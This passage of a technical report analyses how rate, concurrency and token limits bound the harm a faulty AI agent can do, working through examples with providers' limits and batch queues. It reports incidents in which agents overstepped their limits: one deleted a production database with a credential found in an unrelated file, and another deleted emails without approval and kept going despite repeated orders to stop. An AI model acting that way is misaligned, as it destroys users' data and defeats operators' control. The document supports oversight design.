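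The envelopes give the same result. A sliding-window log that allows L calls per window of length W admits at most L⌈t/W⌉ calls in any interval of length t. Rounding up adds less than 1 to t/W, so this is never more than L + Lt/W, the bucket's envelope.

A token bucket can accept traffic that a sliding window with the same nominal limit would reject. A full bucket admits up to 2L requests in its first 60 seconds, while a sliding window admits at most L. If a provider replaces a sliding-window log with a bucket of the same nominal limit, clients that stayed within the old limit won't be affected, but the maximum number of requests a faulty agent can make in a minute doubles.

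The guarantee applies only to a simple bucket. As Mortezaagha and Rahgozar point out, Anthropic also has separate limits for input and output, may enforce limits over shorter intervals, and restricts sudden increases in traffic. In their simulations, a scheduler that planned around known limits finished workflows 45% sooner than a simpler method. It was still refused 1.32 times per run on average, partly because it misestimated how many model tokens calls would use. An agent with such a scheduler could use everything the limits allow without triggering a refusal, so a supervisor couldn't rely on refusals as a warning.

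### Adding a second bucket

A small b prevents large bursts but also gets in the way of honest work that comes in batches. A second bucket can slow the burst down without removing it. Each call then needs a credit from both buckets, and the envelope is

E(t) = min(b₁ + r₁t, b₂ + r₂t).

ATM networks used this arrangement for variable-rate connections. The first bucket sets the long-run rate and the burst's total size, and the second sets the burst's peak speed.

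Suppose the email agent's first bucket holds 60 credits and gains one a second, and the second holds 5 and gains two a second. The agent can send 5 emails at once and 25 in ten seconds, compared with 70 in ten seconds under the first bucket alone. The second bucket is stricter until 5 + 2t = 60 + t, which happens after 55 seconds and 115 emails. From then on, the first bucket limits the agent to one email a second. In general, a burst at the peak rate lasts (b₁ − b₂)/(r₂ − r₁) seconds, where b is a bucket's capacity and r is the number of credits it gains per second.

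The second bucket makes a large difference if someone can stop the agent within ten seconds, but none if they need a minute, because the agent can still send 120 emails by then.

No combination of buckets can reproduce a sliding-window log. Le Boudec and Thiran note that combined buckets always give an envelope made of straight lines that become less steep as t increases. The log's envelope stays flat for a minute and then jumps by 60. But an operator can apply both a bucket and a log. With a bucket of 10 credits and a log of 60 a minute, the agent can send at most 10 emails at once and 60 in any minute.

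### Sixty a minute under each algorithm

The table shows the most calls each limiter admits with a nominal limit of 60 a minute. All the buckets have a long-run rate of one credit a second, and the pair is the one from the last example.

| Limiter | At once | In any minute | In any hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 120 | 120 | 3,660 |
| Sliding-window log | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
| Sliding-window counter | 60 | 119 | at most 3,660 |
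| Token bucket or leaky-bucket meter, b = 60 | 60 | 120 | 3,660 |
| Token bucket or leaky-bucket meter, b = 10 | 10 | 70 | 3,610 |
| Pair of buckets | 5 | 120 | 3,660 |
| Leaky-bucket queue, counting calls as it releases them | 1 | 61 | 3,601 |

(For the buckets and the queue, the figures for a minute and an hour include a call made exactly as the interval ends. Without it they are one lower. The counter's hourly figure is an upper bound, because the exact maximum depends on how the program rounds.)

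These limiters let through between 1 and 120 calls at once, but their hourly totals differ by less than 2%. If a supervisor can stop the agent within a few seconds, changing the algorithm or the bucket size could prevent most of the harm. If stopping it takes an hour, the agent can send about 3,600 emails under any of these limiters, and the only way to reduce that is to lower the limit or add one that covers a longer period.

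## What does a limit on concurrent calls bound?

A concurrency limit counts only the calls in progress, so the number of emails an agent can send under it depends on how long each email takes to send.

The limiter has N slots. A call takes a free slot when it starts and gives it back when it ends. If all N slots are busy, the limiter refuses the next call or makes it wait. AWS's *Understanding Lambda Event Function scaling* gives an example from Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on request and limits how many copies run at once. Ten requests arrive one after another. All existing copies are busy when each of the first five arrives, so Lambda starts a new copy for each. By the time the sixth arrives, the first has finished and its copy is free. The ten requests need only six copies in total, so a limit of six would have admitted them all.

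### From slots to a rate

The average number of calls in progress equals the average rate at which calls start multiplied by their average duration. This is Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof for a period that begins and ends with nothing in progress. Suppose K calls run during a period of H seconds, and their durations add up to A seconds. The average rate is K/H and the average duration is A/K, so their product is A/H. That is also the average number in progress, because each call adds one to the count for exactly as long as it lasts. The result holds however the calls are spaced, but it relates only averages and doesn't give the peak.

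With a limit of N concurrent calls, the average rate can't exceed N divided by the average call duration. A limit of 10 allows up to 5 calls a second if each takes 2 seconds, and up to 200 if each takes 50 milliseconds.

The worst case depends on the shortest time a call can take, d. One slot can't start two calls less than d apart, so in an interval of length t it can start at most ⌊t/d⌋ + 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With N slots,

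E(t) = N(⌊t/d⌋ + 1).

An agent reaches this maximum by filling every slot at once and starting a new call whenever one ends. If sending an email takes 2 seconds, an agent with ten slots can send 60 in ten seconds and 310 in a minute. If it takes 50 milliseconds, the agent can send 2,010 in ten seconds and 12,010 in a minute. Even a limit of one call at a time would allow 1,201 emails a minute at that speed. The limit also doesn't cap the total, which can keep rising for as long as the agent runs.

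The operator chooses N, the number of concurrent calls allowed, but usually can't control d, the time each call takes. A faster server therefore raises the agent's maximum rate, as it can for Amazon SES customers. Calls tend to take longer when more of them are in progress (Brooker, 2018), so doubling N usually less than doubles throughput. This slowdown does little to limit how fast an agent can send email, because a large provider won't slow down noticeably for one agent.

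AWS had the same problem with Lambda. An account has 1,000 slots by default, so code that runs in a millisecond could handle a million calls a second. Srikanta explains in *Understanding AWS Lambda's invoke throttling limits* that a concurrency limit alone isn't enough to protect the systems that route those calls. Lambda therefore also caps calls per second at ten times the concurrency limit, or 10,000 by default. If 20,000 calls arrive each second and each takes 50 milliseconds, they would exactly fill the 1,000 slots, but Lambda refuses half of them.

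A token bucket limits how fast the number of busy slots can rise, because each additional slot uses one credit. In Srikanta's example, the account has 3,000 slots, and the bucket holds 1,000 credits and gains 500 a minute. The account can fill 1,000 slots immediately but needs another four minutes to fill the rest.

Customers can also reserve slots for a single function (a piece of code on Lambda). This limits how many copies run at once, and in that sense the function "can't scale out of control", which AWS lists as a benefit. Under the tenfold cap, a function with ten reserved slots can still handle 100 calls a second. If each call sends an email, the function can send 6,000 emails a minute.

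### Unfinished and unchecked work

A concurrency limit of N bounds the work under way. If a supervisor blocks all new calls, at most N earlier ones can still finish. This hardly matters for fast actions. With a limit of ten, an agent may already have sent thousands of emails by then, with only ten still in progress. The limit matters much more for slow actions. If the agent is copying customer files to the wrong place and each copy takes ten minutes, the supervisor has at most ten copies to cancel.

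The limit can also bound the number of unchecked actions, if each call keeps its slot until someone has reviewed the result. Suppose a reviewer takes 30 seconds per email. With ten slots, at most ten emails are unchecked at any time, and in the long run the agent can send only two a minute because it has to wait for the reviewer. If each call instead frees its slot as soon as the email goes out, the number of unchecked emails can grow without limit.

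Some coding agents limit the number of concurrent agents instead of concurrent calls. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes a default limit of six open agent threads in Codex. Codex can also run a batch job with one worker for each row of a spreadsheet. A limit of six at a time makes a 1,000-row job take longer, but the job still uses 1,000 workers in total.

Claude Code *workflows* are scripts that direct many sub-agents. Inventive HQ reports that a workflow can run up to 16 agents at once, to limit the load on the user's computer, and 1,000 in total, to prevent a runaway loop. The concurrency limit alone wouldn't stop such a loop. If each agent took a minute, a faulty loop running 16 at a time would get through 1,000 agents in 63 minutes and, without the cap on the total, would keep starting more.

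### When a slot doesn't match the work

These bounds assume that a slot stays busy exactly as long as the work does, but many calls only start a job. A request to begin a mass mailing might return in 50 milliseconds, while the mailing runs for an hour. With ten slots, an agent could start 12,010 mailings in a minute. All of them would still be running at the end of the minute, though no more than ten calls would have been in progress at once.

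Agents often start work that runs in the background. Anthropic says a Claude Code workflow runs this way while the session that launched it stays available. To bound such work, a limiter has to count jobs instead of calls, and needs reliable information about when each job starts and ends. Docker, whose software can also run agents in the background, warns that the count it shows for a remote session may leave out tasks that were already running when the user connected.

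A slot can also stay occupied after the work has ended. In *Sub Agent Limit Bug*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a Codex user could start only two sub-agents instead of six before getting the message "agent thread limit reached". Waiting 12 hours didn't help, but restarting the editor did. Another user hit the limit early even though Codex had reported that the older agents were closed. That user couldn't see the agents still running. A user later posted that an update seemed to have fixed the problem.

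A slot that never becomes free makes the limit stricter, which is safe in itself. But if a restart to recover the slot resets the count to zero without ending the old work, the agent gets N new slots on top of whatever is still running.

Timeouts can also let an agent exceed the limit. A limiter may free a slot after a fixed time so that a crashed program can't hold it forever, but unless the timeout also ends the job, the old job may still be running when a new one takes its slot. With ten slots, a 30-second timeout and jobs that take ten minutes each, the agent can start ten more jobs every 30 seconds and have 200 running at once.

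When a user stops a workflow in Claude Code, it stays on display while any of its agents' processes are still running. Claude Code won't relaunch the workflow until they have exited, so two copies of an agent can't run side by side. When an agent stalls, however, Claude Code restarts it from the original prompt, and any files that the first attempt changed stay changed. If an email agent restarted this way with no record of what it had sent, it could send some people the same message twice.

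### What a rate limit leaves in progress

A rate limit, by contrast, controls how often calls start but not how many are running. If every call lasts d seconds, the calls in progress at any moment all started within the last d seconds. A token bucket with capacity b and refill rate r admits at most b + rd calls in that time, so up to b + rd can be in progress at once.

If a bucket holds 60 credits and gains one a second, and each call lasts ten minutes, up to 60 + 600 = 660 calls can be in progress at once. The 60 come from credits the agent had saved up. The 600 follow from Little's law, since starting one 600-second call every second keeps an average of 600 in progress.

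The table compares this bucket with a concurrency limit of ten.

| Each call lasts | Ten slots: most started in a minute | Ten slots: most in progress | Bucket: most started in a minute | Bucket: most in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 12,010 | 10 | 120 | 60 |
| 2 seconds | 310 | 10 | 120 | 62 |
| 10 minutes | 10 | 10 | 120 | 660 |

When an operator applies both limits, the stricter one determines each maximum, so the agent can start at most 120 calls in a minute and have at most ten in progress at any time.

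### Burst size and concurrency

A token bucket can limit how many requests arrive together, but it doesn't track how many are still running. People often mistake its burst size for a concurrency limit. Freitag, in *Burst Throttling on AWS API Gateway Explained*, says of the burst setting in AWS's token-bucket limiter, "So it is your maximum concurrency for the API." AWS's own wording may contribute to the confusion. *Throttle requests to your REST APIs for better throughput in API Gateway* defines the burst as the bucket's capacity, but also describes it as a target maximum for "concurrent request submissions".

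Freitag's example has a rate of 100 calls a second and a burst of 50. A client sends 100 calls in the same millisecond, and 50 get through. If these finish in 100 milliseconds and the client then retries the other 50, 40 of the retries would fail, because a token bucket gains only ten credits in that time. Freitag says the client can retry all 50 at that point, which would be true of a limit of 50 concurrent calls.

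The difference is larger if each call takes ten seconds. A limiter with 50 slots would admit 50 calls, then no more until the first ones ended. The bucket would keep admitting 100 calls a second, and up to 1,050 could be in progress at once.

AWS gives API Gateway a standard rate limit of 10,000 requests a second and a bucket capacity of 5,000. If 5,000 were a concurrency limit and each request took two seconds, a customer could average at most 2,500 requests a second, a quarter of the stated rate. With a bucket, the customer can have up to 25,000 of these requests in progress at once.

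### Limits that follow the server's health

For a server operator, limiting concurrency can be better than limiting the rate, as Moore (2018) argued in a conference talk, *Why concurrency management is better than rate limiting*. One reason, from Netflix's *concurrency-limits-core*, a software library for limiting concurrency, is that operators usually find the rate at which a service fails and set the limit somewhat below it, but this limit soon goes out of date if the number of servers changes automatically.

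Netflix's library uses an *adaptive* concurrency limit, which changes N according to how long calls take. The idea comes from TCP, the internet protocol that sends data more slowly when the network is congested. One of the library's algorithms, Vegas, estimates how many calls are waiting in a queue as

N(1 − shortest call time / recent call time).

If the estimated queue is below a threshold, typically two or three, N goes up by one. If it is above a second threshold, typically four to six, N goes down by one. Suppose N is 20 and the shortest call time is 50 milliseconds. If recent calls also take 50 milliseconds, the estimated queue is zero and N rises to 21. If they take 100 milliseconds, the estimate is ten and N falls to 19.

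Envoy, a program that passes traffic between services, can raise its limit much faster. It multiplies the current limit by a ratio that falls as calls slow down, then adds the square root of the current limit. According to Envoy's *Adaptive Concurrency*, this addition forces the limit up until calls start to take longer. With the ratio at 1, a limit of 100 would reach about 222 after ten updates, which take one second in Envoy's example configuration.

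These methods need careful tuning even for their intended purpose. Uber's *Cinnamon Auto-Tuner* reports that plain Vegas wasn't good enough in production, partly because call times depend on how busy a service is and what kinds of queries it gets.

An adaptive limit protects the server but doesn't bound harm, because it doesn't depend on what the calls do. Deleting a record may take a database little work. If an agent is deleting the wrong records and the database is handling the load easily, the limiter may give the agent more slots. An operator who wants to contain an agent therefore needs both a fixed maximum for N, which Envoy lets them set, and a limit on the rate or total number of calls.

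Researchers have applied the same idea to groups of AI agents. *HiveMind* (2026) adjusts how many calls agents may have in progress according to response times, and separately counts requests and model tokens per minute. *CONCUR* (2026) adjusts how many agents may run at once on a model server, so that they don't run out of memory. It pauses an agent only between steps, such as after the model finishes writing and before a tool runs, and keeps the agent's state so it can resume later. Pausing between steps avoids wasting half-finished work, but a supervisor who used this method to stop a group of faulty agents would have to let each one finish its current step.

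## How do request, token and concurrency limits interact on AI model APIs?

Most agents call their language model through a provider's API. At each step, the agent sends the model its instructions and the task history, and the response contains one or more actions to take next. Limits on these calls therefore also slow the agent's actions, though providers set them mainly to share out computing capacity and control spending.

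One call to Claude Fable 5.2 might read ten model tokens and another close to a million, so providers limit model tokens as well as requests. Each call has to fit within every limit, so whichever limit the agent reaches first determines how fast it can go.

### How each provider counts model tokens

When a call arrives, the provider can measure the prompt but doesn't know how long the response will be. The customer can set a maximum length, called the *output cap* in this report, usually through a parameter named max_tokens. (OpenAI's current interfaces name the parameter max_completion_tokens or max_output_tokens, according to its *What are the best practices for managing my rate limits*.) As of early December 2026, providers used the output cap in quite different ways.

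Anthropic's API has separate token buckets for requests, input tokens and output tokens. It estimates a call's input tokens when the call starts and corrects the estimate during the call. It counts output tokens as the model writes them, regardless of the output cap set for the call.

OpenAI counts a call toward the token limit as its output cap or an estimate based on the number of characters in the request, whichever is larger. At a limit of 150,000 model tokens a minute, a sample figure in OpenAI's documentation, only four calls with an output cap of 32,000 fit into a minute, even if each response is one word. The rule can also undercount, because OpenAI takes the larger figure instead of the sum. A call with 1,000 model tokens of input and 1,000 of output could count as only 1,000.

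Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS offers models from several companies, makes a *reservation*: it deducts an amount before the call starts and corrects it later. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* describes the steps:

1. At the start, Bedrock deducts the input plus the output cap. If the quota can't cover this, it refuses the call.
2. While the model writes, Bedrock periodically adjusts the deduction to match the actual output.
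3. At the end, it charges the input plus the output multiplied by a weight, and returns anything left over.

The weight is 15 for Claude 4.8, 10 for several newer Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, 5 for Claude 4.7 and earlier, and 1 for most other models. If each call reads 1,000 model tokens and writes 250, a quota of 100,000 a minute allows 44 calls at a weight of 5, 28 at 10 and 21 at 15. A customer who moves from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 with the same quota can therefore make only about half as many of these calls.

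*Foundation Model APIs limits and quotas* describes a stricter check used by Databricks, a data-processing company that also sells access to models. Databricks has separate limits for input and output. Before it admits a call, it reserves the call's maximum output against the output limit, and it immediately returns what the model doesn't use. In its example, a call reserves 500 model tokens, the model generates 350, and Databricks returns the other 150.

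Databricks describes its method as both a sliding window and a token bucket, with a "small buffer" for bursts. A customer therefore can't tell whether a limit of 100,000 per minute allows at most 100,000 in any minute, as a sliding-window log would, or up to 200,000, as a full bucket might.

### Which limit binds?

According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the company raised its limits and merged its usage tiers into three on 26 June 2026. For Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, an organisation on the Start tier can use up to 4,000 requests, 500,000 uncached input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute.

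Suppose each of an agent's calls reads 1,000 uncached tokens and writes 250. The request limit allows 4,000 of these calls a minute, the input limit 500 and the output limit 400. The agent can therefore average 400 calls a minute, a tenth of the request limit. The request limit would restrict the agent only if the average call read no more than 125 uncached tokens and wrote no more than 25.

None of these limits directly caps the number of calls in progress, but the output limit indirectly caps how many responses the model can be writing at once. If each call takes six seconds, Little's law gives an average of about 40 in progress at 400 calls a minute. Longer responses don't change this if the model writes at the same speed. Calls that each produce 1,000 tokens over 24 seconds are limited to 100 a minute, which again means about 40 in progress.

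This holds only for the average. If Anthropic's buckets hold a full minute's allowance, an organisation that has been idle can generate 200,000 output tokens in the first minute, enough for 800 calls. Anthropic doesn't count output tokens until the model generates them, so the output limit doesn't restrict how many calls can start together. A full input bucket would cover 500 simultaneous calls, which would go on to generate 125,000 output tokens. The real burst may be smaller, since Anthropic says it can enforce its limits over shorter intervals.

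The limit reached first can differ between models. On the same tier, Claude Opus 5 is limited to 1,000 requests, 2,000,000 input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. The token limits would allow 1,600 of the example calls a minute, so the request limit is reached first.

At 400 calls a minute, an organisation on the Start tier would also reach its $500 monthly spending cap after about 69 minutes and 27,800 calls. Each example call costs 1.8 cents, because Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

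### How caching moves the binding limit

An agent resends much of the same text at every step because each call usually includes the history of the task. Providers can cache the processed text to avoid processing it again. Anthropic and Bedrock don't count tokens read from the cache towards their limits. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million a minute if 80% of them come from the cache.

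The table shows how this affects an agent on the Start tier that sends Fable 5.2 a history of 20,000 model tokens with each call.

| Each call | Request limit allows | Input limit allows | Output limit allows | Calls a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing cached, writes 250 | 4,000 | 25 | 400 | 25 |
| 95% cached, writes 250 | 4,000 | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| 99.5% cached, writes 20 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |

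Caching 95% of the input makes the agent sixteen times as fast and changes the binding limit from input tokens to output tokens. The model then processes 8 million input tokens a minute under a nominal limit of 500,000. In the last row, the responses are also very short, and the request limit becomes the binding one.

An agent stuck in a loop sends almost the same text each time, so most of its input can be read from cache. If cached reads don't count toward the token limit, a limit that holds the agent to 25 calls a minute during varied work might allow hundreds once it starts repeating itself. Cached reads still cost money, at a reduced price, so a spending cap would eventually stop the loop.

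### Reservations and simultaneous calls

On Bedrock, the output cap largely determines how many calls can run at once. If the quota is Q, and each call reads i uncached tokens and has an output cap of m, then the number that can start together is

⌊Q/(i + m)⌋.

AWS gives two examples for a model with a weight of 5. In both, a call has 4,000 input tokens that count towards the quota and produces 1,000 output tokens. Bedrock initially reserves 36,000 tokens if the output cap is 32,000, or 5,250 if the cap is 1,250. In both cases it finally deducts 9,000 tokens from the quota, because each output token counts as five.

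The next table assumes a quota of 100,000 tokens a minute. Its first row uses the cap that applies to Claude Sonnet when the customer doesn't set one, as given in AWS re:Post's *TPM RPM quota monitoring dashboard for Amazon Bedrock*.

| Output cap | Reserved per call | Calls admitted at once | Finally used by those calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 (default) | 68,000 | 1 | 9,000 |
| 32,000 | 36,000 | 2 | 18,000 |
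| 1,250 | 5,250 | 19 | 171,000 |

With the higher caps, most of the quota goes unused while the calls run. With the lowest cap, the calls use 71% more than the whole quota, which can happen because the initial deduction counts each output token once and the final deduction counts it five times. AWS recommends the lower cap and describes its initial deduction as "only slightly higher" than the final one, but in AWS's figures the initial deduction is 3,750 tokens lower.

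A larger weight increases the excess. Suppose the weight is 15, and each call reads 1,000 uncached tokens and generates 1,000 output tokens, the most its cap allows. Bedrock reserves 2,000 tokens per call and admits 50 calls at once. Together they use 800,000 tokens of quota, eight times the limit. The adjustments during processing can block later calls, but the 50 are already running by then.

Customers who follow the advice to lower their output caps therefore get more simultaneous calls from the same quota. This improves throughput, but it also makes a faulty agent's burst larger. Whoever writes the agent's code therefore controls the size of this burst, and could change it without knowing that the output cap affects concurrency.

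Databricks reserves output and counts it against the limit in the same units, so its reservations can't fall short in this way. Its standard output limit for Fable 5.2 and for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is 100,000 tokens a minute. If each call's output is capped at 500 tokens, at most 200 calls can hold reservations at once, and together they can produce at most 100,000 tokens.

Bedrock also has a second endpoint (an address to which programs send their calls), called bedrock-mantle, with different rules. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* explains that it checks the input plus the output cap against an input quota, and counts the actual output against a separate output quota. If the output quota runs out while the model is writing, Bedrock stops it and returns the unfinished response. This enforces the output limit more strictly, but an agent may have to continue from an incomplete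 plan or tool call.

The bedrock-mantle endpoint doesn't limit requests per minute. According to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*, the older bedrock-runtime endpoint doesn't either for some models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. For those models, only the token quotas limit the number of calls, so an agent can make a great many calls if each one is very short.

### Separate allowances for each model

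Each of these limits applies to one model or a small group of models. Anthropic's Start tier has ten separate sets of limits. An organisation that used all of them at once could make 10,600 of the example calls a minute, compared with 400 on Fable 5.2 alone (assuming every model uses the same number of tokens for the same text). Anthropic also has separate limits for its faster, more expensive mode. The two Bedrock endpoints have separate quotas even for the same model.

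Few agents will use ten models, but many programs switch to another model when their requests to one are rejected, which is often what users want. GitLab's *Elevated count of Claude Opus 4.6 rate limit exceeded errors* (2026) reports that on 31 March a surge of traffic, partly from abusive trial accounts, led to rate limit errors for users of GitLab's AI features. Switching to a different model was a temporary workaround. The same switch would let a faulty agent keep sending requests after it had used up its allowance for the first model.

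### Limits on growth

The limits described so far let an agent go from idle to its maximum rate immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI also limit how fast usage can grow, and these are the only limits in this section meant to restrict sudden increases.

Anthropic's *ramp limit* is an organisation's highest recent usage of a model in any one minute, plus a fixed step. It rises with usage until it reaches the ordinary rate limit and falls after a quieter period, though never below a starting amount. Anthropic applies it separately to input and output. A burst within a few seconds can also trigger it.

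The step and the starting amount vary by model and can change. Suppose both are 20,000 output tokens a minute, the ordinary limit is 100,000, and each call writes 250 tokens. An idle organisation could make 80 calls in the first minute, 160 in the second, and so on up to 400 in the fifth. The total is 1,200 calls, compared with 2,000 at the full rate from the start. The difference is largest in the first minute, when the ramp limit allows 80 calls and a full token bucket would allow 800.

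OpenAI's rule of thumb is that once a customer's traffic reaches 1 million input tokens a minute, it should grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that maximum rate, going from 1 million to 10 million takes about an hour and a half. OpenAI can refuse calls if traffic grows too fast, though the exact threshold varies. In its more expensive Fast mode, it may instead process the excess at standard speed, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode*.

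Anthropic's method is more useful for containing an agent because it can work at small scale. An agent that reads 1,000 model tokens per call could jump from zero to 1,000 calls a minute before OpenAI's rule of thumb applied.

Neither method helps much if the agent belongs to a busy organisation. Anthropic compares new usage with the whole organisation's recent peak, and OpenAI counts all of a customer's traffic together. If other programs were using 90,000 output tokens a minute and then stopped, a faulty agent could immediately use that many itself without raising the total. Anthropic's ramp limits also exclude tokens read from the cache, so a looping agent can speed up considerably without adding much to the counted usage.

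### Batches and queues

Both companies let customers submit many requests as a batch, at half the usual price, if they can wait up to 24 hours for the results. Batches have their own limits and don't count toward the ordinary ones. Ramp limits don't apply to Anthropic's batches.

Anthropic limits the number of batch requests waiting in its queue to 200,000 on the Start tier, 300,000 on Build and 500,000 on Scale. A batch can contain up to 100,000 requests and be up to 256 megabytes in size. Each request leaves the queue once the model has processed it, so the limit works like a concurrency limit, and the resulting rate depends on how fast Anthropic processes the queue. Anthropic's *Batch processing* says most batches finish within an hour. At that speed, a batch of 100,000 averages almost 1,700 requests a minute. Under the ordinary limits, 100,000 of the example calls would take Fable 5.2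 over four hours.

OpenAI's queue limit counts a batch's input tokens, rather than its requests, from when the customer submits the batch until it is complete. According to OpenAI's *Batch API*, a batch can contain up to 50,000 requests and a customer can create up to 2,000 batches an hour. That would be 100 million requests an hour, so in practice customers reach the queue limit first. OpenAI sets no limit on the output tokens from batches.

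Anthropic warns that a batch may also go slightly over a workspace's spending limit because it processes so many requests at the same time.

### From model calls to actions

Limits on model calls restrict an agent's actions only loosely, because one call can lead to many actions. OpenAI advises customers who reach their request limit to put several tasks into each request.

By default, Claude can request several tool calls in one response. According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, the customer's program can run them all at once or one after another. Suppose the email agent needs 50 output tokens to request one email. A 250-token response could then request five emails, and 400 such responses a minute would send 2,000.

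Claude has a setting that limits it to one tool call per response. OpenAI has an equivalent, which a user quotes in *Parallel Tool-use Documentation for API models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. With this setting, the email agent needs a new model call for every email. If each call reads 1,000 uncached tokens, the input-token limit allows 500 emails a minute. If the agent caches three quarters of that input, it can again send 2,000 a minute.

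The output limit is the firmer restriction here. At 50 output tokens per email, 100,000 output tokens cover 2,000 emails, however the agent divides them among responses. That 2,000-email limit no longer applies if the model writes a program to send them. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a feature that lets Claude write scripts to call tools in a loop. In its example, one script looks up the expenses of 20 employees, which would otherwise take 20 rounds with the model. Each of the script's tool calls still counts towards Anthropic's rate limits. But the model writes the loop only once and doesn't read the intermediate results, so the token limits hardly slow the script down. The setting that allows only one tool call per response isn't available for these scripts.

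If the agent can run code on its operator's own computer, it could write a script that sends emails directly. Anthropic would then count one tool call, whether the script sent one email or 10,000.

A single request can also start an agent. Anthropic runs agents for customers on its own servers, and an organisation can make 300 requests a minute to create agents, sessions and the environments they run in. Since July 2026, the request that creates a session can also give the agent its first instructions and start it running.

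Batches allow the most actions per submission. Claude can use tools inside a batch, including tools on other companies' servers, and can take several steps for each request. If one of those tools sends email, a single submission of 100,000 requests could send 100,000 emails or more, and none of them would pass through a limiter in the customer's own program. Anthropic slows down web searches in batches to protect the organisation's separate search allowance, so a provider can limit a particular tool as well as the model.

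A batch can also be slow to stop. OpenAI lets requests in progress finish after a customer cancels, which can take up to ten minutes. Anthropic warns that cancelling may not take effect immediately. A supervisor who cancels a batch of emails should therefore expect some to go out afterwards.

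## What should one unit of the limit stand for?

An envelope gives a number of units, and a unit can be a model call, a tool call, a deleted record or a dollar. To turn this number into a bound on harm, an operator also needs to know the worst harm a single unit can do. If that is h, the harm in any interval of length t is at most

h × E(t).

The algorithm and its settings determine E(t), and the choice of unit determines h. An agent limited to 60 emails a minute by a sliding-window log can reach 60 people a minute if each email has one recipient, and 30,000 if each has 500. If the unit is a terminal command, one unit can do anything the agent's permissions allow. When h has no limit, the product of E(t) and h has no limit either, whichever algorithm is used.

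The value of h also has to account for what has already happened. Deleting one of two backups does little harm, but deleting the second may lose everything. An operator who counts deleted backups therefore has to set h to the loss of everything.

### Two incidents from 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database that PocketOS's customers depended on. The company's founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. In an unrelated file, it found an API token that Crane had created for managing web domains, and it used the token to send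 Railway one request to delete the volume.

The deletion took nine seconds. The backups were in the same volume and were deleted with it, leaving PocketOS with a three-month-old copy. Railway recovered the data two days later, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

No limit on calls would have prevented this deletion, because even a limit of one a year allows the first. Crane complains that Railway's API had no rate limit or "destructive-operation cooldown". Either could have delayed a second deletion, but a single deletion caused the damage.

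In February, the other incident happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to shorten its record of the conversation to fit the model's limits, and the shortened version left out her instruction.

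Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshots. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and shut it down. Accounts of how much it deleted differ, and neither of the two here comes from a log. The agent later wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that it deleted the whole inbox.

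The only numerical limit in the commands Willison describes is a maximum of 20 on the results a search lists. According to its comment, another command was meant to trash "EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. A third refers to looping until all the old mail is gone. None shows a limit on deletions, so one command could have reached every old email outside the keep list. The screenshots don't show how many emails each command removed.

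The agent was using a command-line tool called gog. The tool's January documentation, *gogcli* (2026), includes a bulk delete command that takes a search instead of a list of messages, so the number of emails it deletes depends on how many match the search.

A limit of one command a minute would have allowed four commands between 6:00 and 6:03, and the first could have cleared all the old mail. A limit of 20 emails an hour, counting both trashed and archived ones, would have stopped the agent after 20.

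A limit on calls is sometimes enough. The Daily Star also mentions Chris Boyd, a software engineer whose OpenClaw agent sent more than 500 unwanted messages through his iMessage account. If each message needed its own call, a limit of ten calls an hour would have contained the damage.

### Comparing the units

The table compares five possible units for an agent that can send email, delete records and make payments.

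| Unit | Most that one unit can do | What the limiter needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Start any number of actions, if the response contains a script | That a call took place |
| Tool call | Whatever the tool allows, such as emptying an inbox | Which tool the agent called |
| Record changed | Lose or corrupt one record | How many records the request affects |
| Recipient reached | Send one person something they shouldn't have | The full list of addresses |
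| Dollar moved | Lose one dollar | The amount and currency |

The first two are the easiest to count but are the poorest measures of harm. The others are closer to what the operator cares about, but the limiter has to inspect each request, and the operator has to define the units carefully. At PocketOS, a limiter that treated a storage volume as one record would have counted one deletion, whereas one that counted the database's rows would have counted a very large number. A mailing list has one address but may reach thousands of people. A limit on payments should count money going out without subtracting money coming in, or an agent could keep making wrong payments as long as customers kept paying.

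Money is probably the best of these units, because losing $200 is usually about twice as bad as losing $100. The harm from losing a record varies much more, since one deleted email may be an old newsletter and another the only copy of a contract.

### Weighted costs

A limiter can cover several kinds of action by charging more credits for some than for others. In a weighted token bucket, a call with weight w goes through only if the bucket holds at least w credits, and it then uses them. The envelope b + rt now counts credits instead of calls. If no call can do more than k units of harm per credit, the total harm in an interval of length t is at most

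k(b + rt).

The value of k depends on the call whose weight is lowest relative to the harm it can do. If 99 kinds of call have sensible weights and one very harmful kind uses only one credit, an agent that makes only that kind can do far more harm than the operator planned for.

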